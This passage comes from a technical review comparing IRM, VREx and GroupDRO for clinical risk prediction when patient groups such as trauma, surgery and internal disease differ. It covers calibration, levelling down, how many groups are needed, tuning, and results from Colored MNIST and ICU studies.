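$$\min_f \sum_g \left[ R_g(f) + \lambda \left( \left.\frac{\partial R_g(w \cdot f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

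The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between a low loss and invariance. The number $w$ stays at 1 throughout training and is used only to measure whether scaling the model's output slightly up or down would lower a group's loss.

The IRMv1 penalty makes the objective non-convex even for a linear model, so the result can depend on where training starts. The objective also weights every group equally, so even with $\lambda = 0$ the method differs from pooled training unless the groups are equally large. In the invented hospital, trauma's weight would rise from 15% to a third. If IRMv1 improves predictions for trauma patients there, equal weighting may be the reason, so a fair comparison would include a model trained with equal weights and no penalty.

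### The penalty as a test of calibration

For a model that predicts an event, let $s_i$ be the score for patient $i$, meaning the logarithm of the predicted odds, and let $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ be the predicted probability. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. If we multiply the score by $w$, the patient's log loss is

$$\ell_i(w) = \ln\left(1 + e^{w s_i}\right) - w\, s_i\, y_i,$$

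and its derivative at $w = 1$ is $s_i(p_i - y_i)$. The IRMv1 penalty for a group of $n_g$ patients, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is therefore

$$\left( \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} s_i\,(p_i - y_i) \right)^{2}.$$

The log loss is convex in $w$, so a derivative of zero means that 1 is the best multiplier. The penalty is zero when rescaling the model's scores would not improve the fit in that group.

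This is close to a standard check on clinical models. The *calibration slope* is the coefficient $b$ in a logistic regression of the outcome on the score, $a + b s_i$. A well-calibrated model has a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with the high risks too high relative to the low ones. The multiplier in IRMv1 is a slope without an intercept, so it can differ greatly from the calibration slope.

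Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into 800 with a predicted risk of 5% and 200 with a predicted risk of 20%, so it predicts 40 deaths in each part. The table compares three possible results.

| Invented results for 1,000 patients | Deaths among the 800 | Deaths among the 200 | Best multiplier | Calibration slope | IRMv1 penalty before $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
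| All risks too low | 80 | 60 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.021 |
| High risks too high, low risks too low | 48 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.000 |

In the last row, 11.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% died, and the calibration slope is poor. The IRMv1 penalty is still practically zero because the two errors cancel in the sum. When an outcome is uncommon, nearly all scores are negative, and multiplying them by a constant mostly moves all the probabilities up or down together, so the penalty detects an error in the overall level of risk far better than an error in the spread of the predicted risks. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of dying has scores of zero and therefore no penalty, so only the ordinary loss in the objective rules it out.

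Chance also adds to the penalty, because squaring the gradient turns noise in either direction into a positive number. For the well-calibrated model in the first row, random variation in who dies would produce an average penalty of about 0.0004 with 1,000 patients, but 0.008 with a batch of 50. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same group, which makes the estimate right on average, though still noisy for a small group with few deaths.

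### Calibration in every group

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) starts from calibration. It gives the example of a model that assigns some patients a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the prediction relate differently to illness in the two hospitals, and the model may be relying on a spurious feature.

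They prove that if a model is calibrated in every training group, patients with the same predicted risk have the same observed risk in all of them. This is the invariance that IRM seeks, applied to the model's output. They also prove that if patients with the same output have the same observed risk in every group, a single transformation of the output makes the model calibrated in all of them without raising its mean squared error in any.

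Full calibration has to hold at every level of predicted risk, but IRMv1 imposes only one equation per group, and in some known cases a model satisfies all of these equations and still uses a spurious feature. Within a single group, predicting the base rate for everyone is perfectly calibrated but does not tell patients apart, so training still needs the ordinary loss to reward doing so.

Wald and colleagues compared the two measures on Colored MNIST, the usual test for these methods. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training group and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test group. The researchers trained 300 models with different methods and settings, computed both measures for each on held-out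 images from the training groups, and then tested its accuracy in the test group. Average calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with that accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

They also fine-tuned existing models with a penalty on calibration error in each group. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, this raised the accuracy of tumour detection from 66.7% to 75.8% for a model from pooled training, and from 70.9% to 74.0% for one from IRM. These are images grouped by hospital, which is very different from grouping patients by kind of clinical case. But the calibration check is easy to run on any clinical model, by plotting predicted against observed risk separately for trauma, surgery and internal disease and seeing whether the curves agree.

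### From GroupDRO to VREx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, arrive at VREx by extending GroupDRO. They let the group weights in its worst-case average go below zero, down to a limit $q_{\min}$:

$$\min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q_g R_g(f), \qquad \sum_g q_g = 1, \qquad q_g \ge q_{\min}.$$

The maximum is easy to find. It puts the lowest permitted weight on every group except the worst, and everything left over on the worst. With $m$ groups, the objective becomes

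$$(1 - m\,q_{\min}) \max_g R_g(f) + q_{\min} \sum_g R_g(f).$$

If $q_{\min} = 0$, this is GroupDRO. If $q_{\min} = -1$, the invented hospital's internal disease group gets a weight of 3 and the other two get −1 each, so the value is $3 \times 0.36 - 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.68$.

A negative weight extrapolates beyond the known groups in the direction in which they already differ. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training group and 90% in the other. Ordinary mixtures of the two groups can only produce agreement between those figures. A weight of 8 on the 80% group and −7 on the 90% group gives 10%, which is the agreement in the test group. Some such combinations don't describe a possible population, because they would contain a negative number of certain patients. Krueger and colleagues accept this in order to cover larger shifts.

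The lower the limit on the weights, the more any difference between the group risks adds to the objective, and in the extreme only equal risks keep it finite. VREx pushes towards equal risks more simply, by penalising their variance:

$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{m} \sum_g R_g(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \ldots, R_m(f)\big).$$

With two groups, the min-max objective equals the mean risk plus a multiple of the gap between the two risks. VREx uses the square of that gap instead, which Krueger and colleagues found more stable and more effective. Their formula sums the risks, whereas the one above averages them, so with three groups, a penalty weight of 10 here corresponds to 30 in theirs.

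In Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour has a lower risk in the 90% group than in the 80% group, while a model that uses only shape has the same risk in both. On the test group, VREx reached an accuracy of 68.7% and IRM 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for pooled training and 22.3% for GroupDRO. A model given greyscale images reached 73.0%. However, the settings for these experiments were tuned on the test group, which a hospital could not do for patients it has not yet seen.

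*Risk variance penalisation* is similar to VREx but penalises the standard deviation of the group risks instead of their variance. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposes this change because it makes the penalty easier to interpret. The mean risk plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation equals the worst weighted average of the group risks over all sets of weights within some distance of equal weights, where $\lambda$ sets the distance and negative weights are again allowed. The paper describes the method as equivalent to the min-max form. With two groups, one fixed $\lambda$ makes the two objectives identical, but with three or more the matching $\lambda$ depends on the model's risks, so the equivalence is looser. During training, the variance penalty pushes the risks together less strongly as they get closer, while the standard deviation penalty does not weaken.

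### Levelling down

The variance of the risks can fall because the worst group improves or because the best group gets worse. The invented hospital shows how easily the second can happen. Its group losses are 0.25 for trauma, 0.15 for surgery and 0.36 for internal disease. The mean is 0.2533 and the variance is 0.00736, so with a penalty weight of 10 the VREx objective is

$$0.2533 + 10 \times 0.00736 \approx 0.327.$$

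If the loss in surgery rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the mean rises to 0.2867, but the variance drops to 0.00269 and the VREx objective falls to about 0.314. By this measure the model has improved, although its predictions are worse for surgical patients and no better for anyone else. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, a move towards equality that harms some people and benefits nobody. The same change would raise the pooled loss from 0.27 to 0.305 and leave the Group DRO objective at 0.36.

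The derivative of the VREx objective shows when this happens. A small change in the risk of group $g$ counts with the weight

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[1 + 2\beta\,(R_g - \bar R)\Big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. The weight becomes negative once a group's loss is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean, which is 0.05 in this case.

| Weight on each group at the current losses | Pooled training | GroupDRO after many updates | VREx, $\beta = 10$ |
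|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 0.15 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Surgery | 0.35 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Internal disease | 0.50 | 1 | 1.04 |

GroupDRO does little to improve predictions for surgical patients here, while VREx trains the model to predict worse for them. If only the loss in surgery could change, the VREx objective would be lowest when that loss was 0.23, which is worse than the crude rule's 0.20.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that VREx can raise the loss in the groups where the model does best, and argue that good performance elsewhere may require it. This is true in Colored MNIST, where the low loss in the better group comes from using colour, which the model has to stop doing. But the low loss among surgical patients comes mostly from their low death rate, and raising it would not make the model safer in a new hospital. The variance penalty cannot distinguish between these two causes of low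 loss.

### When one group has harder cases

Another problem, besides levelling down, is that VREx assumes a model with the right relations has the same risk in every group, which is true only if cases are equally hard to predict across groups.

Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer in every hospital. No model that uses only smoking status can predict better than one that gives exactly these risks. Its log loss is 0.325 among smokers and 0.056 among non-smokers, so its average loss is 0.217 in a hospital where 60% of patients smoke and 0.110 in one where 20% smoke. VREx penalises the model for this difference in average loss. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in both hospitals, because the model is calibrated in both.

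Wong and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits had more wrong labels than others and the groups contained different digits. The VREx penalty was lower for a model that used only the colour (0.0004) than for one that used only the digit (0.0011), so it favoured the wrong model. On the corresponding images, accuracy in the test group was 58.2% for VREx, 61.3% for IRM and 51.1% for pooled training. Wong and colleagues' own method, which reweights the examples to make the groups comparable before comparing their losses, reached 74.7%. This method requires an estimate of how common each kind of case is in each group, which is difficult to obtain with many inputs. They also chose the settings for all the methods using data from the test group.

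VREx does even worse on the example from Arjovsky and colleagues. The correct rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, has errors of 10 and 20 in the two groups, while the rule $\hat Y = X_2$ has an error of 1 in both. The second rule has a lower average error and no variance, so VREx would choose $X_2$, a consequence of the outcome, over $X_1$, its cause. Krueger and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments with linear models. VREx recovered the true coefficients well when the noise in the consequences varied between groups, but badly when the noise in the outcome varied. In one test with varying outcome noise, the mean squared error of its coefficients was 19.2, against 0.10 for IRM.

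This objection is serious for trauma, surgery and internal disease, because groups like these normally differ in difficulty. One possible repair, which Pfohl and colleagues use for GroupDRO, is to subtract each group's base-rate entropy from its loss. In the invented hospital, this would change the VREx weights to 0.56 for trauma, 0.43 for surgery and 0.01 for internal disease, so none would be negative. Some caution is warranted, because Krueger and colleagues tried a similar correction in their linear tests, subtracting the variance of the outcome in each group. It did not make VREx work where the noise in the outcome varied, and it made results worse where they had been good without it.

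VREx has an advantage over IRM when the groups differ only in their mix of patients and the relation between all the inputs and the outcome is the same in every group. A model that uses every input then already meets IRM's invariance requirement, so IRM adds nothing to pooled training. VREx still shifts weight towards the groups with high losses, which can help if the model is too simple to fit all patients equally well. VREx consistently outperformed IRM on versions of Colored MNIST that combined a misleading colour with a different mix of images in each group.

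### Warm-up and penalty weight

IRM and VREx need more careful tuning than GroupDRO. Krueger and colleagues found that both methods are very sensitive to the size of the penalty and to when it starts. Training begins with a *warm-up*, a period with little or no penalty, and then the penalty increases suddenly. On Colored MNIST, the increase worked best after about 100 passes through the data.

The penalty is delayed because a strong penalty is easiest to satisfy with a constant prediction, so a model penalised too early never learns any useful features. If the penalty starts too late, a large network has already fitted its training cases almost perfectly, so the variance and the gradients are close to zero and the penalty has little effect, as with GroupDRO. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when the model begins to overfit, which a developer can detect using held-out patients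 from the training groups. They derived this rule from Colored MNIST and had not tested it on another task.

There is no standard penalty weight. One team searched values from 100 to 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST, but from 0.0001 to 10 on a set of ordinary photographs. The range is so wide partly because the penalties are squares of small numbers. A difference of 0.1 between two group losses gives a variance of only 0.0025, so a weight of 1 would have little effect. Even a wide search may find few settings that work. On some of the hardest versions of Colored MNIST, none of 340 random combinations of settings made IRM better than chance, while 2% to 24% did so for VREx.

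A strong penalty can make predictions worse. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted deaths in the eICU dataset, using US regions as the groups, and varied the penalty weight for several methods of this kind. The test region was much like the training regions, and the models did best there when the penalty was too small to matter.

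| | GroupDRO | IRM (as IRMv1) | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it minimises | The largest group risk | The sum of the group risks, plus a penalty if rescaling the scores would improve the fit in a group | The mean group risk, plus a penalty on the variance of the group risks |
| What it assumes | New patients come from some mix of the known groups, and a high loss means that the model serves a group badly | Some features carry the same risk in every group, and the known groups differ enough to reveal them | A model with the right relations has the same risk in every group, so the cases are equally hard |
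| Effect of unequal base rates | Moves weight to the group with the most frequent outcome | No penalty if the features explain the difference | Penalises even a perfectly calibrated model, and can level down |
| Penalty weight | None | $\lambda$, with no standard value | $\beta$, with no standard value |
| Warm-up | None | Length of the period before the penalty rises | Length of the period before the penalty rises |
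| Other settings | Step size for the group weights, strength of regularisation or stopping time, and optionally the adjustment for group size | Stopping time, and batches with enough events in every group | Stopping time, and batches large enough to estimate every group's risk |

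## When can a handful of patient groups reveal what is invariant?

IRM and VREx use a few known groups to infer how an input will relate to the outcome in groups outside the training data. Theorists have worked out when this inference is sound, usually for models much simpler than those a hospital would use. Most of their conditions concern the number of groups and how they differ, so we can check whether trauma, surgery and internal disease meet these conditions without training a model.

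### Where invariance provably wins

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the best theoretical case for IRM. It compares the predictors that IRM and pooled training arrive at, and how much data each needs to get there.

Under *covariate shift*, where the groups differ only in their mix of patients, both methods converge to the same predictor and need about the same amount of data.

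IRM does better when an input is a consequence of the outcome, such as extra monitoring for patients who are getting worse, or when the input and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, such as frailty. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, pooled training keeps using such an input no matter how many patients it has. IRM gets within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right coefficients with a number of patients proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many patients.

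Experiments compared IRM with pooled training on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The two methods performed about equally under covariate shift, and IRM did better in the other three versions. But where an unmeasured cause alone made colour misleading, IRM still had an error of 45% in the test group, compared with 70% for pooled training and 50% for guessing.

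The guarantee holds only if some set of features has the same relation to the outcome in every group, the outcome is equally noisy in every group, and there are enough groups. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the required number of groups grows as $n^p$, so a quadratic model with 30 laboratory values would need on the order of 900 groups.

### Three groups and dozens of laboratory values

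*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for the number of groups needed in the linear case. In its model, the stable features shift with the outcome by the same amount in every group, while the spurious features shift by an amount that depends on the group. The developer has unlimited data but sees only a mixture of the stable and spurious features.

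Let $E$ be the number of training groups and $d_e$ the number of dimensions of spurious variation. If $E > d_e$, the IRM solution ignores the spurious features, barring unlucky coincidences. If $E \le d_e$, some predictor meets IRM's constraint exactly while using $d_e + 1 - E$ spurious dimensions. IRM selects this predictor because it has lower risk in the training groups than the best predictor that ignores the spurious features.

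An invented example with three laboratory tests shows how this happens. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each test's average in patients who die and its average in patients who survive.

| Invented differences | Test A | Test B | Test C | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Surgery | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Internal disease | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

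The sum of the tests has a stable relation to death, although no single test does. If the tests vary independently among patients with the same outcome, with the same spread everywhere, and the groups have equal death rates, the best rule for the sum is identical in all three groups and so meets IRM's constraint. But in a burns unit with differences of −0.6, 0 and 0.2, the sum would be lower in patients who die, so the rule would tend to assign higher risk to patients who survive.

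Almost any other numbers would also work, because requiring the same difference in three groups gives three equations, and three tests provide three weights to solve for. With only tests A and B there is no solution, and IRM would have to drop both.

Three clinical groups can therefore expose at most two dimensions of spurious variation. If there are 30 such dimensions, the IRM solution could still use 28 of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to VREx and to the version that penalises the standard deviation of the risks. Wong and colleagues' theorem for their own method also requires more groups than spurious dimensions.

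The number of groups needed depends on how many processes change what the inputs mean from group to group, not on the number of inputs. Many laboratory values move together, and if one or two processes, such as fluid treatment or test-ordering habits, explained every difference in what the values mean, three groups could be enough. That would be a strong assumption about injury, surgery and illness. The theorem also assumes the same base rate in every group, which is clearly false for these three categories.

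### Non-linear models

In the linear case, each new group rules out at least some predictors that rely on unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this can fail for non-linear models. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features for inputs close to those of the training groups, but behaves like a model trained on the pooled data for all other inputs.

Almost every training patient falls in the first region, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In one version of the construction with 30 spurious dimensions, at most 2.4% of training patients fall outside that region, and with 100 dimensions fewer than four in a million do. This predictor is therefore hard to tell apart from the right one using the training data, but on a sufficiently different group it makes the same mistakes as a predictor trained on pooled data.

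This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. With three training groups, the theorem's bound is informative only if, on a typical spurious variable, the new group's average is more than about two standard deviations from every training group's average. Burns patients are probably much closer than that to trauma and surgical patients. The theorem therefore doesn't predict failure on a new clinical category, but it means that a tiny penalty during training is no evidence of how the predictor will perform on patients unlike any in the training data.

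### Passing IRMv1's test with a spurious feature

The problems so far have been with IRM's constraint itself. IRMv1, the version people train in practice, replaces that constraint with a weaker one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents a very simple case where the difference matters.

The outcome $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and two clinical signs take the same values. The stable sign $X_1$ agrees with the outcome in 90% of patients in every group. The spurious sign $X_2$ agrees in 80% of patients in one training group and 75% in the other. Full IRM finds the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone.

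IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the model's output would improve the fit in a group. Take a model $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with squared loss. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation between $X_1$ and $Y$, and let $b$ be the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$, which differs between groups. The model passes the check in a group if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab = w_1a + w_2b.$$

For this to hold at two different values of $b$, the terms containing $b$ must balance by themselves, so $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which leads to the right predictor, $w_1 = a$, or to a model that predicts zero for everyone. The other way is

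$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.33.$$

These extra solutions use the spurious sign and still pass the check perfectly for any value of $b$, so adding more groups of the same kind can't rule them out. IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is one of the extra ones when $X_2$ agrees with the outcome in more than about 72% of training patients. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor, including in a new group where $X_2$ agrees with the outcome only 10% of the time.

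| Method | Training group, 80% agreement | Training group, 75% agreement | New group, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 does worse than pooled training in the new group because it relies more on the spurious sign. This doesn't contradict the linear guarantees, which assume that the groups differ through independent added noise rather than a flipped sign.

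The extra solutions exist only if the stable sign agrees with the outcome in more than 85% of patients with squared loss, or more than about 92% with log loss. Few clinical signs are that accurate, so this particular problem is probably rare in hospital data. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training.

Their result on sampling error is more worrying for hospitals. They took three groups in which the stable sign agreed with the outcome in exactly 75% of patients, then changed the figures to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similarly small changes for the spurious sign. The only predictor that then satisfied IRMv1's condition exactly was one that gives every patient the same prediction. IRMv1 tolerated the change with a moderate penalty, but with a stronger one it abruptly switched to that predictor. In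 a group of 150 trauma patients, chance would typically move a figure of 75% by three or four percentage points.

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor when more than one feature has a stable relation to the outcome. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two such features. One is equally informative in every group, but the other's usefulness depends on how many patients have an abnormal reading. If abnormal readings are common in the training groups, IRM selects the second feature. In a group where almost every reading is normal, its predictions are hardly better than predicting the same risk for everyone.

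### Groups with harder cases

VREx assumes that the right model has the same risk in every group. That assumption was false in the earlier example of smokers and lung cancer, and it is also false for trauma and internal disease, even in the most favourable case.

Suppose a severity score captures everything relevant about a patient, and that in every group 28% of severe cases and 3% of mild cases die. The groups differ only in their share of severe cases, which is enough to produce the invented hospital's death rates of 8% and 18%.

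| Invented case mix | Severe cases | Mild cases | Death rate | Log loss of the perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 20% | 80% | 8% | 0.23 |
| Internal disease | 60% | 40% | 18% | 0.41 |

VREx penalises even this perfect model for the gap of 0.18.

Wong and colleagues remove this gap with *weighted risk invariance*. They compare the groups only after giving each patient in one group a weight equal to how common that kind of patient is in the other. If $x$ stands for the stable features and $p_j(x)$ for their frequency in group $j$, the weighted risk of group $i$ is

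$$R_{i,j}(f) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[p_j(x)\,\ell(f,y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The penalty is the squared difference between $R_{i,j}$ and $R_{j,i}$, summed over all pairs of groups. In the example, a severe case has an average loss of 0.593 and a mild one 0.135. The weighted risk of trauma is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.593 + 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.135 \approx 0.114$. For internal disease the same shares appear in the opposite order, so the result is the same and the penalty is zero.

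The weights depend on the stable features, which the method is trying to find, so Wong and colleagues alternate between estimating the frequencies and training the predictor, with no proof that this converges. Patients of a kind found in only one group, such as those just taken off a heart-lung machine, get a weight of zero and drop out of the comparison. The weights also correct only for case mix, so the weighted risks still differ if severe cases are harder to predict after injury than in infection.

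On five sets of real images, average accuracy was 62.5% for the new method, 62.0% for pooled training, 61.0% for VREx and 60.1% for IRM. The large advantage that Wong and colleagues found for the new method on Colored MNIST thus nearly disappeared. They suggest that VREx may do well on real data where cases happen to be about equally hard.

### When the same value means something different

Every guarantee above assumes that some stable relation exists and is worth finding. For clinical categories, this is the most doubtful assumption. If a high lactate indicates something different in infection than after heart surgery, its relation to death differs between those groups, and more data will not make it invariant.

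Requiring invariance can make predictions worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that in each group 20% of patients have a high lactate and 10% die. Among patients who have had surgery, lactate does not help predict death. Among patients with internal disease, 34% of those with a high lactate die, compared with 4% of the others.

| Log loss of each rule (invented numbers) | Surgery | Internal disease |
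|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone, 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Lactate, read the same way in both groups | 0.340 | 0.277 |
| Lactate, read differently in each group | 0.325 | 0.263 |

With lactate as the only input, IRM has to select the rule in the top row. VREx also selects it over the second rule once its penalty weight exceeds about 17. Measured by log loss, the top rule gives up nearly a fifth of the accuracy achievable for medical patients, and it predicts no better for surgical patients than the rule in the bottom row. A hospital that knows why each patient was admitted can use the bottom rule. The top rule is safer only for a new kind of patient, in whom the meaning of a high lactate is unknown.

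Someone who favours IRM could argue that the risk may well be stable once we know *why* the lactate is high, whether from blood loss, poor circulation or a drug. A rich enough record might allow a model to work out the cause. But the model would have to learn this from three groups, in which the cause of a high lactate is closely tied to the reason for admission.

### What happens as the penalty grows

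Most of these results describe the best solution under a constraint, but in practice a developer raises a penalty weight and watches what the model does. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses this process with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation as it warms. The model's reliance on a feature corresponds to the magnetisation, and the penalty weight corresponds to the temperature.

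In their simplest model, that reliance, $\beta$, is the product of two trained parameters, as in a small two-layer network. It settles at

$$|\beta| = \frac{\left[\,|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\,\right]_+}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the outcome, $\gamma$ is how much the feature varies between groups, $\mu$ is the strength of the ordinary L2 penalty and $m$ is the curvature of the loss. The plus sign means a negative numerator counts as zero. A penalty that acts through $\lambda_2$ can remove a feature at a finite strength, whereas one that acts through $\lambda_4$ only shrinks it. With the constants from one of the paper's experiments ($a = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 0.2$), setting $\lambda_2$ to 1.05 removes the feature, while the same value of $\lambda_4$ reduces its influence by about a third.

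None of the three methods in question has a dependable $\lambda_2$ effect:

- **VREx** shrinks a spurious feature gradually and leaves some of it at any finite penalty weight, provided that the groups have equal losses before the model uses the feature.
- **IRMv1** can behave erratically, with reliance on the feature rising and falling as the penalty grows and then dropping sharply. One group's penalty is zero both when the model ignores the feature and when it uses it exactly as that group's data suggest, with a hump in between.
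- **GroupDRO** reduces reliance on the feature at first, but it may then level off. It only reweights the groups, so it keeps whatever still helps with the mix it has settled on.

The proviso for VREx matters here because trauma, surgery and internal disease start from unequal losses. This adds a term to the variance penalty, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_g, c_g)\,\beta$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss without the feature and $c_g$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the outcome in that group. If a spurious feature is most informative in the group with the highest loss, using it narrows the gap between groups, so the penalty encourages the model to use it. The added term would favour a shortcut that works mainly for internal disease and further discourage one that works mainly for surgical patients.

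Wang and colleagues checked their predictions with small networks on simulated data and on images built from MNIST, but not on clinical data. The overall patterns held. In the simulations, the penalties began to damage stable features earlier with 256 examples per group than with 8,192, and many hospitals would have closer to 256 trauma patients with complete records.

They also built a case in which two features each vary between groups but are stable in combination. Penalising the features separately destroyed the useful combination. A penalty that accounted for the combination preserved it and still suppressed the shortcut, but only because the researchers supplied the true pattern of variation between groups. A finite number of training groups can't determine that pattern without further assumptions about causes. The sum of the three invented laboratory tests poses the same problem. It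 could reflect a real physiological balance or be a coincidence in those three groups, and their data would look identical either way.

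## How do the three compare when the groups are kinds of clinical case?

A direct test would train all three methods with trauma, surgery and internal disease as the groups, then report the error for each group. The closest studies each lack part of this. The only one that covers all three methods does not define its training groups. Others divide patients by clinical category, but test only IRM or a different kind of fix.

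### Six outcomes, 187,427 patients, unknown groups

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents cDEEP, a model that predicts six outcomes in intensive care patients up to 24 hours ahead. The outcomes are acute kidney injury, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe failure of the lungs), circulatory failure, delirium, sepsis and death. The paper compares cDEEP with IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and *dropout*, which is ordinary training that switches off random parts of the network at each step to limit overfitting. The comparison has no plain pooled model, so dropout has to stand in for one.

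The records come from 187,427 patients in eICU and MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. The model makes a prediction every two hours from up to 14 days of history. Its 39 inputs are mostly vital signs and laboratory values, plus age, sex and ethnicity. They don't include the reason for admission or any drugs, so no input directly records whether a patient came from an operating theatre, an accident or a medical ward.

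Two tests measured domain generalisation. In the main test, the models trained on patients aged 75 or younger and were tested on 51,617 patients aged 76 or older. In the other, they trained on admissions up to 2014 and predicted outcomes for later ones.

IRM, VREx and GroupDRO also need groups within the training data, but Cheng and colleagues don't define theirs. *Causally-distilled Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* and its supplement refer to "domains" without explaining what a domain is, and never name trauma, surgery or internal disease as groups. The abstract mentions better results "across different patient groups", but this refers to the age and date splits, which separate training patients from test patients. The study is therefore evidence about older and later patients, and it can't show how the methods behave when the groups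 are kinds of clinical case.

The missing definition also makes the results hard to interpret. If the groups were age bands, GroupDRO would probably have given the most weight to the oldest training patients, who die most often and most resemble the test patients. Any gain would then come from training on more relevant patients. If the groups were the two databases, a gain would have to come from differences between Boston and the rest of the United States. If the groups were random, they would all have nearly the same risk, so the methods would have little to correct.

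### Small gains on older patients

| AUROC, trained on ages up to 75, tested on 76 and over | Dropout | GroupDRO | VREx | IRM | cDEEP, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| ARDS | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.659 |
| Circulatory failure | 0.799 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.832 |
| Death | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Delirium | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
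| Sepsis | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.958 |

All three methods beat dropout on every outcome, and IRM did best each time. Its gain over dropout ranged from 0.004 for sepsis, where dropout already ranks patients very well, to 0.038 for ARDS. For death, AUPRC rose from 0.155 with dropout to 0.195 with IRM, while VREx and GroupDRO both reached about 0.17.

Part of IRM's advantage may come from the age input. Every test patient is older than every training patient, so a network that relies on age has to extrapolate. If the unknown groups happened to differ in how age relates to the outcomes, IRM would have discouraged that reliance. This would help on this test, but not on a new kind of clinical case with patients whose ages were covered in training.

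Cheng and colleagues give no results for the four rival methods on patients aged 75 or younger, so readers cannot tell whether IRM's gain on older patients came with worse performance on younger ones.

### A collapse on later patients

The same methods gave very different results when the split was by date.

| AUROC, trained on admissions up to 2014, tested on later ones | Dropout | GroupDRO | VREx | IRM | cDEEP, all inputs |
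|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.884 | 0.639 | 0.743 | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| ARDS | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.679 |
| Circulatory failure | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.813 | 0.833 |
| Death | 0.892 | 0.771 | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| Delirium | 0.763 | 0.646 | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| Sepsis | 0.937 | 0.744 | 0.924 | 0.937 | 0.948 |

IRM roughly matched dropout, except on delirium, where it was clearly worse. VREx did much worse than dropout on kidney injury and circulatory failure, and GroupDRO did worse on every outcome. GroupDRO's AUPRC for death was 0.065, less than half of dropout's 0.157.

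The later patients can't be the reason, because dropout trained on the same years and ranked them well. Something must have gone wrong in training. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this, and write only that this split led to conclusions similar to those from the age split, which is true of cDEEP's lead but not of the other methods' results.

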